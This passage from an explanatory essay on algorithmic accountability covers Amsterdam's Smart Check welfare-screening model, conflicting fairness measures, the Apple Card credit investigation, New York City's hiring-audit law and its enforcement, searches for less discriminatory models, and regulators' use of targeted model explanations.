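The lender could not then remove the area deduction just before Ana complained, or secretly use a harsher formula for her than for Ben. But it could still seal a formula that already contained the deduction and apply it to everyone. The proof establishes what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*, which a discriminatory rule can also satisfy.

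Even a forum that can read the rule may not know whether to accept it. Selbst and Barocas point out that people usually judge a rule by whether it makes intuitive sense, and that machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that don't. They therefore want organisations to document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. Ana's lender could have reached the same formula by testing other inputs and finding that only the area improved its predictions, or without looking for an alternative. Its records could show which happened, and the second would be much harder to defend.

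### A readable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did most of this voluntarily when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists obtained the code through a public records request, and the city ran further tests for them on its own data. Officials and critics explain their views in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

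When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias. The city had good reason to be careful. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud in a national scandal that also involved an algorithm, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

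Smart Check is an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up contributions from its inputs, so people can see how much each one raises or lowers the score. It has 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

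The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also examined whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which organisations seldom do before they replace people with software.

The first version treated applicants unequally by nationality, so the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality whose applications had warranted investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the opposite for applicants of Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap in the test data, and the city then ran a pilot with real applicants in 2023.

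| Who screened the applications | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch people | More for women |
| First model, test data | Nearly twice as likely for non-Western as for Western nationalities | 14% more likely for men |
| Reweighted model, test data | Almost equal | Still more likely for men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | More for Dutch people | 22% more likely for women |

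The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, so chance may account for part of the reversal. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women (invented figures that match the 22%). If the model treated both sexes alike, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in six. But the model also failed at its main task, because it sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a consultancy.

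### Fair by which measure?

Amsterdam wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three others for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
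| Share of blameless applicants that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

"Blameless" here means that the application did not warrant investigation. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The table implies that, in the experts' opinion, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. The city admitted that such judgements were partly subjective, so bias may have affected these percentages too.

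When groups differ in this way, their fairness measures conflict. Suppose 60 out of 100 people in one group and 40 out of 100 in another have made serious errors. A model finds three quarters of the errors in each group, and three quarters of its flags are correct in each group. That sounds fair, but consider the people who made no errors:

- In the group with 60 errors, the model flags 45 people correctly and 15 wrongly. Those 15 are 38% of the 40 blameless people.
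- In the group with 40 errors, it flags 30 people correctly and 10 wrongly. Those 10 are 17% of the 60 blameless people.

The general relationship is

> share of blameless people flagged = (people with errors ÷ people without) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of errors found

For the first group this gives (60 ÷ 40) × (15 ÷ 45) × 0.75 = 0.375. The first term differs between the groups, so blameless people can face the same risk in both only if at least one of the other terms differs too. The only exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly or never finds an error.

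A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even if it can't close them all, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But the measures did conflict in Amsterdam, where reweighting narrowed the gap in the city's measure and considerably widened the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken. Reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

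The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But if the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group in the table, it would still have flagged 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26% of blameless Dutch ones, so a blameless applicant might well have preferred a different measure.

### What readability contributed

The city discovered the bias by counting the wrong flags in each group. This required the applicants' nationality and sex, and an expert's verdict on each case, none of which was in the model.

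Readability also let the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, discuss the proposed inputs, and the city responded by using fewer of them and dropping age. It let journalists invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. The model's design was meant to let staff see which data had led to a flag.

But reading the model could not have revealed that its bias would reverse in the pilot, because the reversal depended on who applied. Lighthouse Reports could partly explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. But the journalists found no simple reason why the model wrongly flagged more women than men.

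Openness also did little for the project's opponents. The Participation Council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should end, but had no power to stop it. City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Groot Wassink had to answer to them, and later told them that if he had defended a biased algorithm, "there would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me". The prospect of justifying the results to people with political power apparently mattered more than the earlier objections.

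The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still has an entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*. The city last changed it in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended. The entry lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It explains how the model worked but doesn't mention that it failed.

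Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen applications again, although the city's test found that they wrongly flagged more women and Dutch people. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, sees the return to caseworkers as a way of avoiding that problem.

### A bad explanation without unlawful discrimination

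Goldman Sachs explained its Apple Card credit decisions badly, but a New York regulator found no unlawful discrimination. One man had received a credit limit twenty times his wife's. The regulator did not simply accept the bank's reply that its algorithms were not given customers' gender.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women whose other characteristics are alike, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department also made the bank explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department, and the bank could explain every one. The reasons included income, debts and missed payments, and none was unlawful.

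The customers had not received such explanations. The man who first complained said a customer service agent could not tell him why the limits differed. The law required reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. After the complaints became public, the bank reviewed the cases of the man's wife and another woman within days, raised both limits and dropped the waiting period. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

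Many couples believed they should get the same credit limit because they shared their money. The investigators found that husbands and wives often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

That finding depends heavily on which applicants are compared. If wives are left off mortgages more often than husbands, they will have shorter credit histories and may get less credit, even when the bank treats identical histories the same way. The same method could clear Farah's lender, because a man with 2 years in his job would also score 44. The department itself wrote that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, and called unequal access a systemic problem.

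### Compulsory audits in New York City

The Apple Card investigation included an *outcome audit*, which compares a system's decisions and errors across groups. New York City began requiring a simple version for hiring software in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test them every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates.

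The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

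*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. A company also has a reason not to publish an audit, since a disparity in the results could help someone sue it. The fine for one violation could reach at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

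The published audits have their own weaknesses. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some auditors combined data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit based on little or none of its own hiring data. At least one used randomly generated scores, which don't measure how the tool treats people.

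The biggest problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 25 people of unknown sex. If all 25 were women, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 32% if none of them advanced and 65 ÷ 125 = 52% if all of them did, so the women's ratio could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The applicants of unknown race or sex are unlikely to all belong to one group, and under a milder assumption the figure was 28%.

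*Null Compliance* notes that most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model and training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process. A tool with a ratio of 0.9 could be part of a process whose overall ratio is much lower.

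Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an inspection by the State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. A law that depends on complaints won't work well if the complaints get lost, and job seekers seldom know which software assessed them. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations.

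### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An audit can show that a rule disadvantages a group, but the organisation may reply that it needs the rule. That reply can be tested by looking for a model that works as well and does less harm. The models in a Rashomon set predict almost equally well but may treat groups differently. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies in areas covered by civil rights law should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model.

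Farah's lender could go about it like this:

1. Train many models, with different inputs and settings.
2. Discard those that predict repayment noticeably worse than the current formula.
3. Compare the average scores of men and women under each remaining model.
4. Choose the one with the smallest gap, and check it on new applicants.

Suppose a formula that counts years in *any* job over the past seven years predicts repayment just as well as one that counts years in the current job. If men average 6 years of work in that period and women average 5, and each year earns 2 points, the average gap in points for work history is 2 instead of 6. The lender could then hardly claim it needed the old rule.

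The last step matters because a model can have a small gap in the test data by luck, which becomes more likely as the lender tries more models. Amsterdam's reweighted model also looked fair until real people applied. The search also requires data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which many organisations don't collect, and someone has to decide what counts as "noticeably worse". In the United States, the CFPB's new rule on credit discrimination removes much of the legal pressure to search, unless a court overturns it.

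### Aiming the explanation at the harm

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue that lenders should be allowed to use complex models even if regulators can't examine every detail of them. Regulators would check a short description of each model, which would have to cover the right things. They argue that allowing only simple models usually sacrifices too much accuracy.

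In their example, a company's hiring manager scores applicants with an algorithm. Whether an applicant has a degree explains most of the variation in the scores, but gaps in the CV explain most of the difference between men's and women's scores. A typical explanation tool would report on degrees, because it selects the inputs that best summarise the model's overall behaviour. But a company worried about sex discrimination needs to know about the gaps.

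Blattner and colleagues tested this on the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The records contained 518 variables but not race, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. In their simulation, a regulator describes the lender's model by a linear formula with only five inputs. It picks them in one of two ways:

- The *agnostic* explanation uses five inputs that together predict repayment well.
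- The *targeted* explanation uses five inputs that together predict well whether someone belongs to a minority.

The regulator then sets the weight that each of the five inputs must have in the description, and the lender adjusts its model to match:

> new score = lender's score − lender's five-input description + regulator's five-input description

Everything the description doesn't capture stays as the lender wanted it. The table shows the results for borrowers the models had not seen, when everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85% gets a loan.

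| What the lender may use | Approval gap between majority and minority | Gap in average predicted repayment | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Only a five-input model | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.1103 |
| A complex model with an agnostic check | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.1025 |
| A complex model with a targeted check | 0.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.1031 |

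Both checks produced smaller gaps and better predictions than the simple model. That is a strong argument against banning complex models just because nobody can read them. The advantage of the targeted check over the agnostic one is less clear. The targeted check removed the approval gap at this particular cut-off, but it reduced the gap in predicted repayment only from 4.6 to 4.0 points and made the predictions slightly worse.

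The simulated regulator is also better informed than most real ones. The researchers built its ideal model from the same records to work out its preferred weights, and a regulator with such good data could compare approval rates directly. But checking a model before launch avoids the wait for results. Borrowers in this study had up to two years to default, and even then a regulator may not be able to tell whether poor results came from a bad model or bad luck. Blattner and colleagues therefore expect the best regulation to combine checks of explanations with penalties for bad outcomes.

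### Who has to answer in 2026

New York City's law makes employers responsible for tools that they often can't inspect. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sees the same problem more widely. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, it concludes that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

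The committee heard evidence of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and of software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It calls the law "patchy and confused". Several British regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, so a person may find that none can help. To give people a forum, in Bovens's sense, which they now lack, the committee recommends a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

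American states and cities are taking different approaches. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for those decisions, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York City's audit law does not itself prohibit discrimination. The city has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how AI employment tools affect employees. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city relies on its own agencies to tell it which software they use.

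These rules mostly concern decisions that legislators already worry about, and a forum can't judge a system that nobody has thought to test. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that audits and regulation concentrate on specified uses such as hiring, and looks for disparities in everyday activities instead.

### From a gap to its cause

Because so many problems are visible only in outcomes, regulators may seem not to need explanations. A lender can search for a less discriminatory model without understanding any of the candidates, and Amsterdam narrowed its gap by reweighting the data without knowing what had caused the gap.

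But an organisation that doesn't know the cause of a gap may choose a bad remedy. Suppose an audit tells Farah's lender that women score 6 points less than men on average. The lender could add 6 points to every woman's score, which would close the gap but disadvantage men because of their sex, much as the Finnish lender did. It would be better to start with the formula, where the points for years in the current job account for the whole gap. The lender can then reconsider that rule, and find out why women change jobs more often and whether their earlier work predicts repayment too.

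Amsterdam's repair failed on new applicants. A repair based on the cause might not have done better, but the city would have had a reason to expect it to last. An audit also measures averages, so it will not uncover a mistake in one applicant's file.

Trade unions and campaigners need explanations for a similar reason. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (March 2026) describes explanations as "not a silver bullet" but a necessary step towards holding companies accountable. It asks employers to keep a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, showing how much each input counts, so that workers can bargain over them collectively. If nobody can describe an input in ordinary words, the employer should say so and explain how it built the tool and how it checks the results for discrimination.

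Explanation also matters in the law on indirect discrimination. Once Farah has shown that women are at a disadvantage, the lender has to justify the rule that causes this. If the rule gives 2 points for each year in the current job, a court can ask what the points are for and whether a rule that counted earlier jobs would serve the same purpose. If the lender has only an unreadable model, it can argue that the model as a whole predicts repayment well. The court can ask for a comparison with other models, but it can't ask whether the lender needed the rule, because nobody has identified it.
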